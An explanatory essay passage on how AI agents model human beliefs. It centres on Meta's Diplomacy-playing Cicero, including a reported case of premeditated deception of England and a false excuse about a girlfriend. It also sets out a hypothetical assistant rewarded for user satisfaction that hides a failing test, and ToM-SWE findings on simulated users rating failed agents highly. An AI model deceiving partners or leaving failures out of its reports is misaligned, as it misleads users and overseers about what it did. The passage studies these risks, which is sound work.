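People can learn from experience how an agent behaves, as Overcooked players did when they learned to work around their partners' rigid habits. Berger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* that experiments on human-AI collaboration should include such learning and test it. A study that gives people a few minutes with an unfamiliar agent mostly measures the expectations they arrived with. This applies to Riedl and Weidmann's result too, because the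 advantage of good perspective-takers might shrink or grow once everybody has learned what the chatbot can see.

### Cicero and misleading a partner

In the cases so far, both partners wanted the same thing. When they want different things, one can use the same predictions to mislead the other. Most children who knew where Maxi would look could also work out where his lie would send a rival. A person or agent has to know what a partner falsely believes before correcting or exploiting that belief.

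Diplomacy is a board game built on this ambiguity. Seven players control the powers of Europe, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once. They need allies to do well, but no promise is binding. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that negotiated with people in ordinary language. It worked roughly as follows:

1. It predicted what each player would do from the positions on the board and the messages so far.
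2. It used these predictions to choose its own moves and the moves it wanted from others.
3. A language model wrote messages to fit those planned moves.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense or would damage its position.

Cicero played 40 anonymous online games, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Its language model is primitive by current standards, but few later systems have linked dialogue so explicitly to a model of other players' intentions.

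Meta's researchers said they had designed Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke to. The main safeguard was the third step, which was supposed to make Cicero's messages reflect what it planned to do. But Cicero could change its plan after sending a message. A player who had relied on its promise was then as exposed as if Cicero had lied, and nothing in the design required Cicero to keep the promise or warn the player.

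Peter Park and colleagues argued in *AI deception* (2024) that the problem went beyond changed plans. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany that Germany would move into the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone moved there, and told Germany that England trusted it. Cicero had made the conflicting plan before the promise, which Park and colleagues call premeditated deception. The safeguard was meant to prevent this behaviour, but the messages alone are not enough to tell whether Cicero represented England's belief as false or had learned from human games what players in France's position tend to write.

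Another of their examples looks more like imitation. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The reply was false, but a model trained on people's messages could produce it without considering what anyone believed.

Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues made nearly the opposite criticism in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people and found that Cicero won mainly through better tactics and had difficulty with both deception and persuasion. So Cicero shows that a system built to be honest can mislead its partners, but there is only weak evidence that Cicero was good at misleading them or that its victories depended on doing so.

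Training can reward an assistant for misleading the user even when the assistant isn't competing with anyone. Suppose it has written a program that fails one test. It predicts a 30% chance that the user will be satisfied if it reports the failure, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. If training rewards the assistant only when the user replies that they are satisfied, leaving the failure out has the higher expected reward, and an assistant that predicts replies more accurately will identify that option more reliably. If the reward depends instead on whether the program passes its tests, hiding the failure doesn't increase it.

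Zeng and colleagues' assistant revises until it predicts a satisfied reply, so it could in principle have learned to please the user instead of helping. Its training reward makes this less likely, because it depends almost entirely on a check of the finished work, with a small deduction for the user's effort. Other work, such as an essay or advice, is harder to check, and developers may have to rely mostly on the user's reaction.

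In ToM-SWE, Zhou and colleagues similarly found that simulated users sometimes gave high ratings to an agent that had failed the task. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 21.5% when the agent had a model of the user and 8.8% when it didn't. The researchers read 44 of these cases and concluded that the users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, and had not been misled about the outcome. This is somewhat reassuring, but the simulated users had the full description of the problem and hints about its solution. Real users often ask for help because they have neither, and they would find it harder to notice that a considerate, well-explained answer was wrong.
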